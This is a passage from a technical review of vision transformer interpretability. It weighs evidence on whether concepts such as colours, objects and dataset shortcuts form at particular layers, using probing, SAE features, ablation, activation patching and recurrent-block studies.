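Dorszewski and colleagues also fine-tuned three of the ViTs on two new tasks, one with 200 bird species and one with eight types of blood cell. Fine-tuning generally reduced the number of different concepts in late layers. After fine-tuning on blood cells, the share of colours and textures grew, while the share of organisms, objects and activities shrank. After fine-tuning on birds, the share of colours grew, but the share of natural elements and organisms, the category that contains birds, grew only a little on average.

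CLIP accounted for much of that small increase. Its late layers shifted strongly towards natural elements, yet it reached only 80% accuracy on the birds. The supervised ViT reached 84%, and DINOv2, whose concepts barely changed, reached 87%. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 already had suitable concepts. The blood cell results matter more for the ordered view because they show that a ViT's late layers need not be devoted to objects. When the task depends on colour and shape, some units in those layers encode simpler properties instead.

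The depth of a concept can also change during a network's initial training. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, trained SAEs on the CLS vectors from every layer at many points during training and tracked the layer at which each feature was easiest to detect. Features moved mostly early in training, more often towards earlier layers than deeper ones, and then settled. This doesn't refute the ordered view, because simple features could still form in earlier layers than complex ones throughout training. But "wheels form at block 6" would describe only one network at one point in its training. Järve and colleagues also caution that SAE features can differ between runs or mix several properties, and they treat the features only as candidates.

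### Features labelled by people

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* labels SAE features by hand, so it relies on neither a fixed word list nor single units. The researchers trained SAEs on the residual stream at each layer of a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2, then annotated 200 features per layer, about 6,600 in all. Many early features respond in just one patch of an image, so the annotators often couldn't interpret them from the top images alone. When they also looked at the patches that activated each feature most strongly, many early features that had seemed meaningless became easy to describe.

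In all three models, the features progressed from colours and lines in early layers to object parts and objects in later ones. One feature in layer 0, the first layer, responded to L-shaped corners, but not when the corner was split between patches. A feature in layer 5 responded to the foreheads of many different animals. The early layers also contained features that responded to fixed positions in the image, such as a particular row or column, which do not fit on a scale from colours to objects.

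The middle layers generally scored lower for interpretability than the early and late ones. The researchers rated 640 visualisations per layer as interpretable ("yes", 1), possibly interpretable ("maybe", 0.5) or not ("no", 0), without knowing which came from SAE features and which from raw units. Sixteen people with no background in the field also gave ratings. Both groups found SAE features easier to interpret than raw units at every layer. Some middle-layer features responded to things like vanishing points or the narrow space between two objects.

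The dip is awkward for the ordered view, because the steps from colours to objects should lie in the middle layers. Those steps may be there but lack short names. Many middle-layer features may also represent geometry or layout that is neither simple nor a stage on the way to an object. The word-labelling study could not have detected such a dip in the number of labelled units, because it used each layer's own average as the cutoff, which leaves a similar number in every layer.

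### Tracing a late concept to earlier ones

Labels in the right order do not show that a network builds its late concepts from the early ones. The residual replacement model tests this by treating the ViT as a graph. Each SAE feature is a node, with its activation averaged over all tokens, and links join features in neighbouring layers. For a feature u and a feature d in the next layer, the importance of the link is

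I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u − u′)

where m is the target class's logit minus the average logit over all classes, and u′ is the median activation of u across the dataset. Suppose a "green" feature has strength 3 in a picture and a median of 1. If each extra unit of "green" raises a "green apple" feature by 0.5, and each extra unit of that raises m by 2, the link's importance is 2 × 0.5 × 2 = 2. The formula estimates how much "green" adds to the class score through "green apple" alone.

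The method builds a graph by first selecting the features in the final layer that matter most for the class. It then steps back one layer at a time, keeping the features with the strongest links to those already selected. For a picture of a Granny Smith apple, with three features kept per layer, the graph contained mainly features for green in layers 0 to 5. Round shapes appeared at layer 6, round fruits at layer 8, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths at layer 9. A separate graph for a curve detector started with colour contrasts, which fed into lines and then into curves. Earlier researchers had found the same sequence in a CNN.

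Some links carry a feature forward almost unchanged, while others seem to combine features. In the Granny Smith graph, the researchers compared the directions of linked features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions. Two features in layer 3 had similarities of 0.44 and 0.48 with a feature in layer 4, and their combination had a similarity of 0.62. The closest single feature in layer 3 was a better match than the combination, at 0.68, so this is suggestive evidence of combination at best.

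To check whether the graphs account for predictions, the researchers measured how much of the class score remained when they kept only the selected features. Averaged over graphs of different sizes, these features preserved 94% of the score for the supervised ViT, 85% for DINOv2 and 82% for CLIP, compared with about 30% for randomly chosen features. The evidence for the links between features is weaker. Removing selected features from the supervised ViT reduced the later selected features by 54.5% on average, compared with 35.6% for random graphs.

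Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, read similar graphs largely from learned weights. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, which turns the input of each MLP into a few active features and uses them to reproduce the outputs of that MLP and later ones. Each feature s has an encoder vector e, which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector δ for every layer it writes to. The weight from s to a later feature t is

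w(s → t) = (Σₗ δₛ,ₗ) · eₜ

where the sum runs over the layers between them. Some features with large weights between them almost never occur together, so Chen and colleagues multiplied each weight by how often both features are active in the same data. The resulting graph does not depend on any single picture, although it does depend on the dataset.

Gradients were used to find the links in CLIP that were active for a single picture of a school bus. The features ran from "blue" and "grid" through "wheels" and "windows" to "working vehicle" and "school bus". The general graphs differed between models. The supervised ViT had mostly links between neighbouring layers and a "cat" feature by layer 8. CLIP had dense links among its deep layers, while DINO, a predecessor of DINOv2, had its strongest links between shallow and middle layers. All three can fit the ordered view, but the layer at which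 a concept appears depends on how the network learned.

Both methods draw links only from earlier to later layers, so their graphs would show concepts building up over depth whatever the labels were. The evidence that simple concepts form first is that early features tend to have simple labels, but some do not. In the residual replacement model's graph for a tabby cat, features that the researchers labelled as whiskers appeared at layer 2, four layers before the round shapes in the apple graph. As with the early "water" features, this label may be too specific, and the features might respond to any thin pale line on fur.

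### The main objection: what a label leaves out

Each label in these studies summarises the inputs that activate a unit or feature most strongly. An appendix to *CLIP-Dissect* shows that, for the most interpretable units of two ResNets, the labels fitted the top 0.1% of pictures by activation quite well, but many pictures in the top 1% and 5% were only loosely related to the label. Colour labels continued to fit better than labels for more complex concepts. If ViTs behave similarly, the claim that colours appear early is better supported than the claim that late units represent objects.

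Some of this mismatch is unavoidable. The top 1% of 113,305 pictures is over 1,100 pictures, but ImageNet's validation set has only 50 of each class, so even a perfect school-bus unit's top 1% would include many pictures of other things. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) proposes measuring how much a unit's weaker responses matter by setting the unit to zero and computing what share of the resulting change in the network's performance comes from the inputs that activate it most. If all inputs matter equally, the top 1% will account for 1% of the effect, and a label based on them would miss nearly everything the unit does.

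Defenders of the ordered view can reply that methods with different weaknesses agree. Activation maximisation needs no word list, and neither did the people who annotated SAE features. Dorszewski and colleagues also used a separate network, trained on human ratings of 9,600 pictures, to score the visual complexity of the five pictures that most activated each unit. Average complexity rose with depth in every ViT except DINOv2, where it peaked in the middle layers, fell slightly and rose again at the end. This reply works well against the charge that the vocabulary created the order, but less well against the charge that extreme examples are misleading, since all these methods rely on extreme examples in some form.

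Removing a feature can show whether the network uses it, which a label alone cannot do. Chen and colleagues took 50 ImageNet classes and, for each one, replaced the activations of the ten most strongly linked earlier concepts with their averages. Accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.22 in CLIP, from 0.70 to 0.44 in the supervised ViT and from 0.76 to 0.62 in DINO. Replacing random concepts lowered accuracy by at most 0.04, and in CLIP accuracy rose to 0.66. The strongly linked features therefore affect predictions, though the test doesn't establish that a feature labelled "wheels" matters because it represents wheels.

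Colour labels are lost in late layers, but the residual stream may still contain colour information from earlier blocks. Dorszewski and colleagues labelled only what each block's MLP adds to that stream, so the category shares are better evidence about which concepts each MLP adds than about everything available at that depth.

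## The view that concepts are spread over depth

The best evidence for the view that concepts are spread over depth is that researchers have tested versions of three predictions of the single-block view and mostly found otherwise. If a concept such as "water" formed at block 6 alone, the activations just before and after block 6 should differ sharply, removing block 6 should destroy the concept, and a classifier that wrongly relies on water should have learned to do so mainly at block 6.

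### Layers that resemble each other

Raghu and colleagues computed CKA between every pair of layers in several ViTs and ResNets, most of them trained on JFT-300M, a Google dataset of about 300 million images. The ResNets' layers fell into lower and higher stages with little similarity between them. The ViTs had high similarity almost everywhere, even between layers near the input and layers near the output. The lower half of a ResNet's layers matched roughly the lowest quarter of a ViT's, and the upper half matched the next third. The remaining ViT layers did not closely resemble any part of the ResNet, probably because they mainly update CLS, which ResNets lack.

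A ViT needs fewer layers to reach the same point, possibly because its first block already mixes local and global attention. Raghu and colleagues grouped the heads of this block by average attention distance and compared each group's output with the lower layers of a ResNet. Similarity fell steadily as attention distance increased. So the first block of a ViT contains the kind of local content that a CNN computes early, alongside more global content that differs from it. This fits the spread view, although global content can be simple, such as the average colour of the whole picture. The mixture also depends on training, since large ViTs trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images did not learn to attend locally in their early layers and performed much worse.

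To find out why the layers of a ViT are so similar, Raghu and colleagues measured the ratio of the length of the vector each skip connection carries to the length of the vector the sublayer adds to it. The ratio was much higher in ViTs than in ResNet-50, so a ViT sublayer changes its input relatively little. The sublayers contributed a lot to the patch tokens and little to CLS in the first half of the network, and the reverse in the second half.

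They then trained several ViTs from scratch, each without the skip connections in one chosen block. The layers before that block no longer resembled the layers after it, although the layers within each group still resembled one another. Removing the skip connections from a middle block lowered performance by 4%. The skip connections therefore produce much of the similarity by carrying earlier content forward. The modest drop shows that a ViT can classify fairly well even when its early and late layers have little in common.

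### Removing blocks and blocking attention

Bhojanapalli and colleagues also found that many later blocks of a ViT had highly correlated activations, although the CLS token still changed quickly there. To test whether the similar blocks were redundant, they removed one block, attention sublayer or MLP at a time from trained ViTs, without retraining. Except for the first block, removing any single block or sublayer did not substantially reduce accuracy. Earlier researchers had found similar results in ResNets.

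When Bhojanapalli and colleagues removed several blocks at random, always keeping the first, accuracy fell gradually. Larger models tolerated more removal, while models pre-trained on more data tolerated less. The researchers suggest that models pre-trained on more data use more of their capacity. If so, how easily a block can be removed may partly reflect how much spare capacity the model has relative to its training data.

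Removing attention sublayers did more harm than removing the same number of MLPs, while the opposite seems to be true in language models. This matters for the ordered view because its clearest evidence comes from labelled units in MLPs, which the network can lose more easily. Removing one sublayer also reduced accuracy less than removing the whole block. If the two sublayers in a block depended closely on each other, removing one could have done as much damage as removing both.

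These results count against the idea that the whole network depends on one middle or late block. They are weaker evidence about any single concept, partly because accuracy is an average over 1,000 classes. Removing a block that mattered for only 20 of those classes would lower accuracy by at most two percentage points.

The same researchers also restricted attention at test time so that patches could attend only to other patches within a certain horizontal and vertical distance, while CLS could still exchange information with every patch. Accuracy declined gradually as they reduced the distance. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen connections usually lowered accuracy more, so the models rely more on nearby patches than their design requires.

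In a stricter test on a ViT-B/16 pre-trained on JFT-300M, Bhojanapalli and colleagues prevented patches from attending to each other in some blocks. This greatly reduced accuracy in the first blocks but had relatively little effect in the last ones. Patches seem to need information from each other early on, whereas the last blocks can work mostly by moving information between the patches and CLS. The spread view cannot explain this difference if it means that every block does a little of everything.

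### Copying a ViT with two or three blocks

In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) proposed that a trained ViT's layers form a few consecutive phases, and that the layers within each phase repeatedly apply roughly the same operation. They measured the cosine similarity between each token's representations at different layers and found contiguous groups of similar layers in a range of ViTs.

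An algorithm then finds the boundaries between the phases. Let S(p, q) be the average similarity between layers p and q. For a chosen number of phases, the algorithm looks for the division with the highest value of

Σ over phases [ (1/n²) Σ S(p, q) ]

where n is the number of layers in a phase and the inner sum runs over all pairs of layers in it. Suppose a network has three layers, with similarities of 0.9 between layers 1 and 2, 0.5 between 2 and 3, and 0.4 between 1 and 3. Grouping the first two layers gives (1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.9)/4 + 1 = 1.95, while grouping the last two gives 1.75, so the algorithm puts the boundary after layer 2. For deeper networks it builds up the best division one phase at a time, which avoids having to try every combination.

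With two phases, the algorithm divided the 12-block version of DINOv2 into layers 1–7 and 8–12. With three, it split the second phase into layers 8–10 and 11–12. With four, it also split the first phase into layers 1–4 and 5–7.

Similar activations do not prove that the layers perform the same operation, so Jacobs and colleagues built copies of DINOv2 that use one block per phase. The two-phase copy applies its first block seven times and its second block five times, which takes about as much computation as the original. They trained each copy to reproduce the activations after every layer, so that it could not reach the right answer through different intermediate steps. A copy trained only to predict each layer's activations from the correct previous ones had an accuracy of about 4%, because it never learned to handle its own errors, so training also had to include the copy's own outputs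 as inputs.

The researchers then froze the copies and trained linear probes on them. On ImageNet, the copy with two distinct blocks reached 81.2% accuracy, 96% of DINOv2's 84.5%, and the copy with three reached 83.0%, or 98%. The copies did less well on tasks that depend on spatial detail. On labelling every pixel by category, the two-block copy scored 39.6 and the three-block copy 43.0, compared with 47.5 for the original and 44.6 for a smaller version of DINOv2. Two distinct blocks are therefore enough to reproduce most of what the probe needs to classify an image, but they lose more of the information about where things are in it.

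Jacobs and colleagues also replaced layers in the original DINOv2 with other layers from the same network. Accuracy held up when the replacement came from the same phase and collapsed when it came from a different one. If layer 4 can replace layer 5, it makes little sense to say that a concept forms at layer 5 because of something special about that layer's weights. But part of this tolerance may have a simpler explanation. If DINOv2 can do without most single blocks, as the ViTs in the removal experiments could, it should also tolerate a replacement that makes a small, familiar change.

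The copies are weaker evidence of repetition than their accuracy suggests, because each repeated block receives the number of the current layer and uses it to rescale its outputs. The block can therefore behave somewhat differently at each repetition. In a test early in the training of a three-block copy, adding this mechanism raised accuracy from 72.7% to 75.2%. In smaller experiments, Jacobs and colleagues found untrained ViTs even easier to copy than trained ones, so part of the repetition must come from the architecture. Training can also strengthen the repetition. When the researchers randomly skipped layers during training, the layers became more similar and the copies more accurate.

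### A ViT with only one block

In *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026) tested the extreme case of this idea by training ViTs with a single block applied 12 or 24 times. They trained these models from scratch rather than copying a trained network, and compared them with standard ViTs of the same width, trained in the same way and with the same amount of computation.

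| Vector width | Applications of a block | ImageNet accuracy, distinct blocks | ImageNet accuracy, one shared block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 12 | 78.2% | 68.1% |
| 768 | 12 | 78.9% | 77.9% |
| 1,024 | 24 | 80.8% | 80.5% |

At a width of 768, sharing one block across all depths reduced the number of parameters from 86.6 million to 8.6 million and lowered accuracy by only one percentage point. Since every depth in such a network has the same weights, weights specific to one depth cannot explain why a concept forms at that depth.

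The narrow network lost ten points of accuracy. Neither more repetitions nor more attention heads closed the gap, but more distinct blocks did. Accuracy was 72.9% with two blocks, each applied six times, and 78.1% with six blocks, each applied twice, almost the same as with 12 distinct blocks. Separate weights at different depths thus matter more when each token has fewer dimensions. Byra and colleagues tested only image classification, including transfer to other datasets, so tasks that need more spatial detail might depend more on distinct blocks.

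### Where a network learns to rely on a shortcut

Unlike these experiments, *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) follows a particular kind of concept, the shortcut. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training images but fails elsewhere, such as labelling a bird by the water behind it. The paper examines which layers are responsible for the errors that a shortcut causes.

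The researchers used three datasets. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the cue was a handwritten digit blended into the top left corner that indicated the class. In Waterbirds, the cue was the background, and in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, it was a correlation between gender and hair colour. Each dataset had a clean version, in which the cue did not predict the label, and a skewed version, in which it almost always did. In the stronger skew, they replaced 127 of every 128 clean images with a version whose cue matched the label.

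They tested one small ViT, DeiT-Ti, and three CNNs: VGG-11, ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt-T. VGG-11 is an older design without skip connections. They divided each network into six segments. The first was the initial convolution and the last was the linear classifier. In DeiT-Ti, the initial convolution turns patches into tokens, and the four middle segments each contain an equal share of the transformer blocks.

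The researchers trained two networks side by side from the same starting weights, one on clean images and the other on skewed versions of them. After every training step, they copied some segments from the clean network into the other. These segments therefore learned only from clean images, while the rest of the network learned from skewed images and adapted to the copied segments. The researchers also did the reverse, copying segments from a skewed network into one that otherwise learned from clean images. Training everything together matters because a segment retrained later, on top of a finished network, might learn different features.

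For a set of segments G, they defined two measures, using error rates on clean test images:

encoding(G) = error(all skewed) − error(G clean, rest skewed)

forgetting(G) = error(G skewed, rest clean) − error(all clean)

Encoding measures how much skewed training of G leads the rest of the network to rely on the cue. Forgetting measures how much damage skewed training of G does even when the rest of the network learns from clean images. Both are divided by the total damage, error(all skewed) − error(all clean).

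For DeiT-Ti on Waterbirds, the error was 2.0% after clean training and 19.9% after skewed training, so the total damage was 17.9 points. The published shares imply that using clean versions of the first three segments in the skewed network would lower the error to about 10.8%, removing 51% of the damage. Using skewed versions of those segments in an otherwise clean network would raise the error to only about 2.6%, adding 3% of the damage. Skewed training therefore changes how the early segments represent the background, which makes later layers more likely to use it, but leaves nearly all the information about the bird in place.

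Tsoy and Konstantinov first tested single segments on the digit shortcut. Making one segment clean removed at most 49% of the damage in DeiT-Ti, 53% in VGG-11, 66% in ResNet-18 and 76% in ConvNeXt-T, so no single segment accounted for the whole shortcut. The six encoding shares for DeiT-Ti add up to 151%, which would make sense if the cue has to pass through several segments, each of which can partly block it. Forgetting showed the reverse pattern, with one skewed segment among clean ones causing at most 1% of the damage in DeiT-Ti and 10% in VGG-11, presumably because the other segments could compensate.

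They then added segments one at a time from the input onwards and recorded how much each increased the total. The results for Waterbirds, in per cent of the total damage, were:

| Measure and network | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding, DeiT-Ti | 1.2 | 19.1 | 30.3 | 24.6 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| Encoding, ResNet-18 | 6.7 | 11.7 | 18.9 | 27.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
| Encoding, VGG-11 | 4.5 | 9.8 | 18.9 | 51.6 | 14.9 | 0.6 |
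| Encoding, ConvNeXt-T | 7.2 | 2.6 | 15.0 | 62.4 | 13.0 | 0.2 |
| Forgetting, DeiT-Ti | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 5.6 | 23.0 | 68.6 |
| Forgetting, ResNet-18 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 28.6 | 67.0 |
| Forgetting, VGG-11 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 29.8 | 67.3 |
| Forgetting, ConvNeXt-T | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 79.8 |

Encoding is spread fairly evenly over the four middle segments of DeiT-Ti. In ConvNeXt-T, most of it falls in segment 4, but that segment is wide, containing nine of the network's 18 blocks. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shallow layers mostly encode the misleading cue and deep layers mostly forget useful features. "Shallow" is relative here, because segments 4 and 5 together account for about half of the encoding or more in all four networks.

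The term "forgetting" also needs some care, because the features that identify the bird must still be largely available in DeiT-Ti's final activations. The last segment is only the linear classifier, and training just this classifier on clean images, with everything before it still skewed, would undo 68.6% of the damage. The skewed classifier must therefore give those features too little weight. Only segment 5's 23.0% share of the damage suggests a sizeable loss within the transformer blocks.

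Where encoding occurred depended mainly on the dataset, which explained 46% of the variation, and the architecture, which explained 26%. Forgetting depended more on the training algorithm and on how often the cue matched the label. The two measures helped predict which segments to freeze, or train at a different speed, to weaken a shortcut. This is some evidence that they capture something real about how shortcuts form, though they did not predict the effect of changing weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They also describe where training creates the dependence on a shortcut, not which layer first represents water.

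### Similar layers can do different work

Layers can be highly similar even if each one adds something new. Suppose every block adds a vector at right angles to the current state and one-fifth as long. Neighbouring states would have a cosine similarity of 0.98. After 12 blocks, the first and last states would still have a similarity of 0.79, even though each block had added a different direction. If one of those directions represented water, a similarity map would hardly show which block added it.

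The same weights can detect different features at different depths because they act on different activations. Byra and colleagues used activation maximisation on three MLP units in their single-block ViT. The images that most activated these units were simple, repetitive textures at early steps and more structured patterns at later steps. This resembles the progression that Ghiasi and colleagues found across the separate blocks of standard ViTs. Three units are only an illustration, but the network's predictions also developed in stages. When the researchers stopped the computation early and classified the image from the current CLS token, accuracy stayed low for about six steps and then rose sharply.

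A pruning experiment provides stronger evidence that the steps differ. Byra and colleagues broke each weight matrix into separate directions and estimated how much each direction mattered at each step. They then removed 60% of the directions from the matrix that computes attention values. Accuracy remained at about 54% when they chose which directions to keep separately for each step, but fell to about 23% when they kept the same ones at every step. Accuracy also fell when they used the directions chosen for one step at a different step. So the single block uses partly different directions at different steps, although many of the directions matter at most steps.

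Concepts can form in order even in a model with phases, for a similar reason. DINOv2 can be copied using two or three blocks, each applied repeatedly, yet people who labelled its SAE features found a progression from colours and lines to parts and objects. A repeated operation could build a wheel from curves over several layers, just as applying the same blur repeatedly makes a picture smoother each time. The collapse after swaps between phases is also easier to explain if later phases depend on content that earlier ones produce.

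The shortcut results show a similar order. In DeiT-Ti, the first three segments accounted for 81% of the encoding of the digit, 51% of the background and 16% of the gender cue. The gender cue was also encoded latest in the three CNNs, although the digit did not always come before the background. This is roughly what the ordered view predicts if a digit in a fixed corner is easier to detect than a person's gender. Tsoy and Konstantinov's results are therefore evidence against a single site for each shortcut, but they also suggest that more complex cues are encoded over a deeper range of layers.

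## The view that a concept is not used where it can be read

On the third view, asking where a ViT forms the concept "water" combines the questions of where a probe can read the concept and where changing it alters the label. If the answers differ, a depth found for one question cannot be used to answer the other, but the ordered view and the spread view both tend to treat the two as one question.

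A network can ignore information that a probe reads easily and use information that a linear probe reads badly. Suppose a token consists of two numbers, a and b, and the next layer gives a weight of 1 to a and 0 to b. If b is positive for water and negative for land, a probe can read the background perfectly, but changing b has no effect on anything later. Now suppose a and b are each +1 or −1, and the picture contains water exactly when they are equal. No straight line separates the equal pairs from the unequal ones, so a linear probe gets at most three of the four combinations right. The MLP in the next block is nonlinear, so it can compute the answer from the same two numbers.

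*When and How Long?* (Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss, 2026) reports a case of the first kind in language models that reason about time. Removing a direction that a probe could read almost perfectly had no effect, while another set of directions in the same layer was essential.

In *Representation Is Not Reliance*, Gröbner, Arnold and Clement (2026) searched a vision model trained on a shortcut for the visual patterns that carried it, then looked for the same patterns in a model trained without the shortcut. The second model still separated these patterns from other content, although its training had not rewarded using them to predict the label. The patterns remained traceable through most layers and weakened only in the last stage, where the network pools spatial detail. Deliberately weakening them changed how much the predictions relied on them. If both kinds of model represent a shortcut,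 plotting probe accuracy by layer may not distinguish them.

Correlation can also make such a curve misleading. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) object in *ICON Decomposition* that audits testing concepts one at a time for decodability also flag concepts that merely correlate with the outcome.

### A ViT that counts shapes

Huang and Chang made both measurements on their shape-counting ViT. They had fine-tuned a model trained on ImageNet, using 100 synthetic pictures for each count from one to ten. The pictures showed squares that filled one patch and rectangles that filled three. The network reached 100% accuracy on both the training and test pictures.

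In the basic experiment, one picture contained a square (A) and a rectangle (B), and the other contained only A. Huang and Chang copied activations between the model's runs on the two pictures, one layer at a time, and recorded at which layers this changed the predicted count.

| Copied activations | From | Into | Change in count | Layers where it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's tokens | Two shapes | One shape | 1 to 2 | Early |
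| Empty tokens at B's location | One shape | Two shapes | 2 to 1 | Early |
| A's token | Two shapes | One shape | 1 to 2 | Middle |
| A's token | One shape | Two shapes | 2 to 1 | Middle |
| CLS | Two shapes | One shape | 1 to 2 | Final |
| CLS | One shape | Two shapes | 2 to 1 | Final |

The first two rows are expected, since adding or deleting B's tokens in the early layers is much like adding or deleting the shape itself. The next two are more surprising. Both pictures contain A in the same place, so copying its token doesn't add or remove a shape, yet the count still changes. A's token must therefore contain some information about the rest of the picture by the middle layers.

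The probes gave a different order. In early layers they read the count poorly from every kind of token. In the middle layers, accuracy on CLS rose sharply to over 90%, while accuracy on the shape tokens climbed more gradually and passed 90% only in the final layers. So copying the shape tokens could change the count in layers where a probe could barely read it from them, but no longer did so by the layers where a probe could read it well. A probe could also read the count from CLS several layers before copying CLS had any effect.

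Huang and Chang offer a tentative explanation. In the middle layers, attention moves information from the shape tokens into CLS, so changing a shape token changes what is written there. Copying CLS at that point has little effect because later blocks continue to write into it. By the final layers this writing has stopped, and CLS alone determines the answer. The explanation requires that what the later blocks write outweighs the copied content, which the skip connections carry forward. It also doesn't explain why copying B's tokens into the one-shape picture no longer raises the count in the middle layers, since those tokens should contain traces of the count by then.

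The three mismatches are not equally good evidence. The probes may have read the middle-layer shape tokens poorly partly because their test was harder. A probe has to pick the exact count out of ten, whereas copying a token only has to switch the model's count between 1 and 2. If a shape token recorded only whether the picture contained other shapes, copying it could switch that count, but a probe trained on it would be right only about 20% of the time. The probes also had little training data, with one token of 768 numbers from each of 750 pictures.

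Tests with more shapes suggest that the middle-layer tokens do contain something vaguer than a number, which raises the count without determining how far. Huang and Chang copied the rectangle's tokens from a picture of a rectangle and two squares into a picture with only the rectangle. The count rose from 1 to 2 at layers 7 and 8 (numbering the layers from 0), but never to 3. In a similar test with four shapes, the rectangle's tokens raised the count from 1 to 2 at layers 6 to 8. Copying one square's token as well raised it to 3 at layers 6 and 7, but copying two squares' tokens never raised it to 4.

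Changing the shape tokens in the final layers has no effect partly because the class scores are computed from the final CLS token alone. For the same reason, copying CLS after the last block must change the prediction completely. The layers just before the end are more informative because the architecture still allows shape tokens to affect the prediction there. In the four-shape test, the effect had already vanished at two of these layers, 9 and 10.

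The CLS token in the middle layers is the best evidence for the third view, because neither objection applies to it. A probe can read the exact count from it with over 90% accuracy, and the network later reads its answer from the same token, but copying the token in the middle layers does not change the prediction.

It is uncertain how far this generalises. Huang and Chang tested one trained checkpoint on 20 pairs of pictures from a single synthetic task, with shapes that fitted the patch grid exactly. Real objects cross patch borders, and recognising one, unlike counting, rarely depends on combining information from the whole picture.

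### When replacing the background stops working

Wang and Lu worked with more realistic pictures and with both architectures. Besides Waterbirds, they used UrbanCars, a set of car pictures in which the background and a second object each act as a shortcut. For each picture they made a matched version without one of these cues. They kept a pair only if removing the cue lowered the logit of the originally predicted class by at least 0.5.

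They then measured two things at each depth. One is the recovery score R from replacing the activations at the cue's location. The other, which they call locality, measures where in the layer the two runs differ:

L = Σ over cue locations ‖h(u) − h′(u)‖ / Σ over all locations ‖h(u) − h′(u)‖

Here h(u) is the activation vector at location u for the original picture, and h′(u) is the vector for the picture without the cue. In a ViT the locations are tokens, and CLS counts as outside the cue. Suppose 100 of the 197 tokens in a ViT-B/16 cover water. If each of them differs by 2 between the two pictures and every other token differs by 0.5, then L = 200/248.5, about 0.80. If all tokens differ by 1 at a later block, then L = 100/197, about 0.51.

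Wang and Lu define "lock-in" as the first layer at which R is at most 0.20 and stays there for three consecutive layers. From that layer on, replacing the activations at the cue's location no longer undoes most of the cue's effect. They trained each network three times and tested 17 points in ResNet-50 and 13 in ViT-B/16, including one before the first block in each.

| Dataset and network | Pairs where locality fell first | Pairs with lock-in | Median lock-in depth (middle half of pairs) | Pairs where the best correction came before lock-in | Gain in worst-group accuracy from correcting before lock-in |
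|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 84.7% | 90.8% | 0.61 (0.54–0.69) | 88.2% | 7.4 points |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | 88.5% | 93.1% | 0.57 (0.50–0.65) | 91.0% | 8.6 points |
| UrbanCars, ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 86.2% | 0.66 (0.57–0.75) | 83.4% | 6.1 points |
| UrbanCars, ViT-B/16 | 82.9% | 89.4% | 0.62 (0.54–0.71) | 86.7% | 7.0 points |

In most pairs, the difference between the runs began to spread beyond the cue's location at layers where replacing that location still undid the cue's effect. This supports a slightly different form of the third view, because it shows that a cue can leave a trace outside the location where its effect can still be controlled. A map of the differences at mid-depth would show traces of water in many tokens, although the water tokens still controlled most of water's effect on the label.

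The order is not very surprising, because at the input the only differences are at the cue's location, so L starts at or near 1 and falls as soon as attention or a filter carries any of these differences elsewhere. R falls only once the later layers can get most of the cue's effect from those other locations. The depths are more informative, but the ViT locks in only 0.04 earlier than the ResNet on each dataset, while both networks lock in 0.05 later on UrbanCars than on Waterbirds. The dataset therefore matters at least as much as the architecture, as it did for the depth at which networks learn to encode shortcuts. In a 12-block ViT, lock-in can begin only at multiples of 1/12, such as 0.50 or 0.58, so the median of 0.57 probably comes from averaging over the three runs.

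Some lock-in follows from the design of a ViT. R must be 0 after the last block, because CLS is never among the replaced tokens. Lock-in is harder to explain in ResNet-50, which averages all 49 final positions to compute its class scores. Wang and Lu replaced every position that was at least a quarter background, which is most positions in a typical bird picture. After the last block, R is the share of the logit change that comes from those positions. For R to be below 0.20 there, the few positions filled mainly by the bird would have to supply over 80% of the background's effect. This is possible, because each final position can draw on the whole picture. R may instead rise again near the end, since the formal definition of lock-in requires only three low scores in a row, although Wang and Lu describe the loss of control as persistent. This result needs replication by another group more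 than any other in the preprint.

### Correcting the network before lock-in

If lock-in marks a real change, a correction at the cue's location should work better before lock-in than after. Wang and Lu tested this with a method they call Evidence Reset. For each training pair, they chose the layer before lock-in with the highest (1 − L) × R, with both scores limited to between 0 and 1. The product is high when the cue has begun to spread but its location still controls the prediction.

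The method leaves the classifier unchanged and trains two small additions to it. One predicts the best layer from the picture and a mask of the cue. The other removes the activations at the cue's location and uses the surrounding activations to rebuild them as they would be without the cue. At test time, the method therefore needs the mask but not the matched picture.

The main measure was worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and cue the classifier handles worst, such as waterbirds on land. These are averages over the two architectures:

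| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.8% | 47.7% |
| Removing the cue from the picture | 85.7% | 63.8% |
| Correction at the best single layer for all pictures | 91.4% | 73.9% |
| Evidence Reset | 93.8% | 77.3% |
| Correction at the layer chosen with the matched picture | 94.8% | 79.1% |

Correcting the activations accounts for most of the improvement, and choosing the layer separately for each picture adds 2.4 points on Waterbirds and 3.4 on UrbanCars. This added gain is modest, but it is consistent with lock-in depths that vary a good deal between pictures.

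The comparison of corrections before and after lock-in gave larger gaps, of 6.1 to 8.6 points, but it may be biased. The module that rebuilds activations is normally trained on each pair only at a layer before lock-in. If Wang and Lu used the same module for the comparison, it may do worse at later layers partly because it was trained less on them. The share of pairs where the best correction came before lock-in also needs a baseline, because with lock-in at a depth of about 0.6, a layer picked at random would come before it more than half the time.

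### Spread or settled

Defenders of the spread view can object that "lock-in" suggests a settled prediction, which the experiment does not show. The water's influence may have moved into the bird tokens, where a change could still alter the prediction. On this reading, a failed local replacement is evidence that the concept has spread over the picture, but it does not show when the network finishes using the concept.

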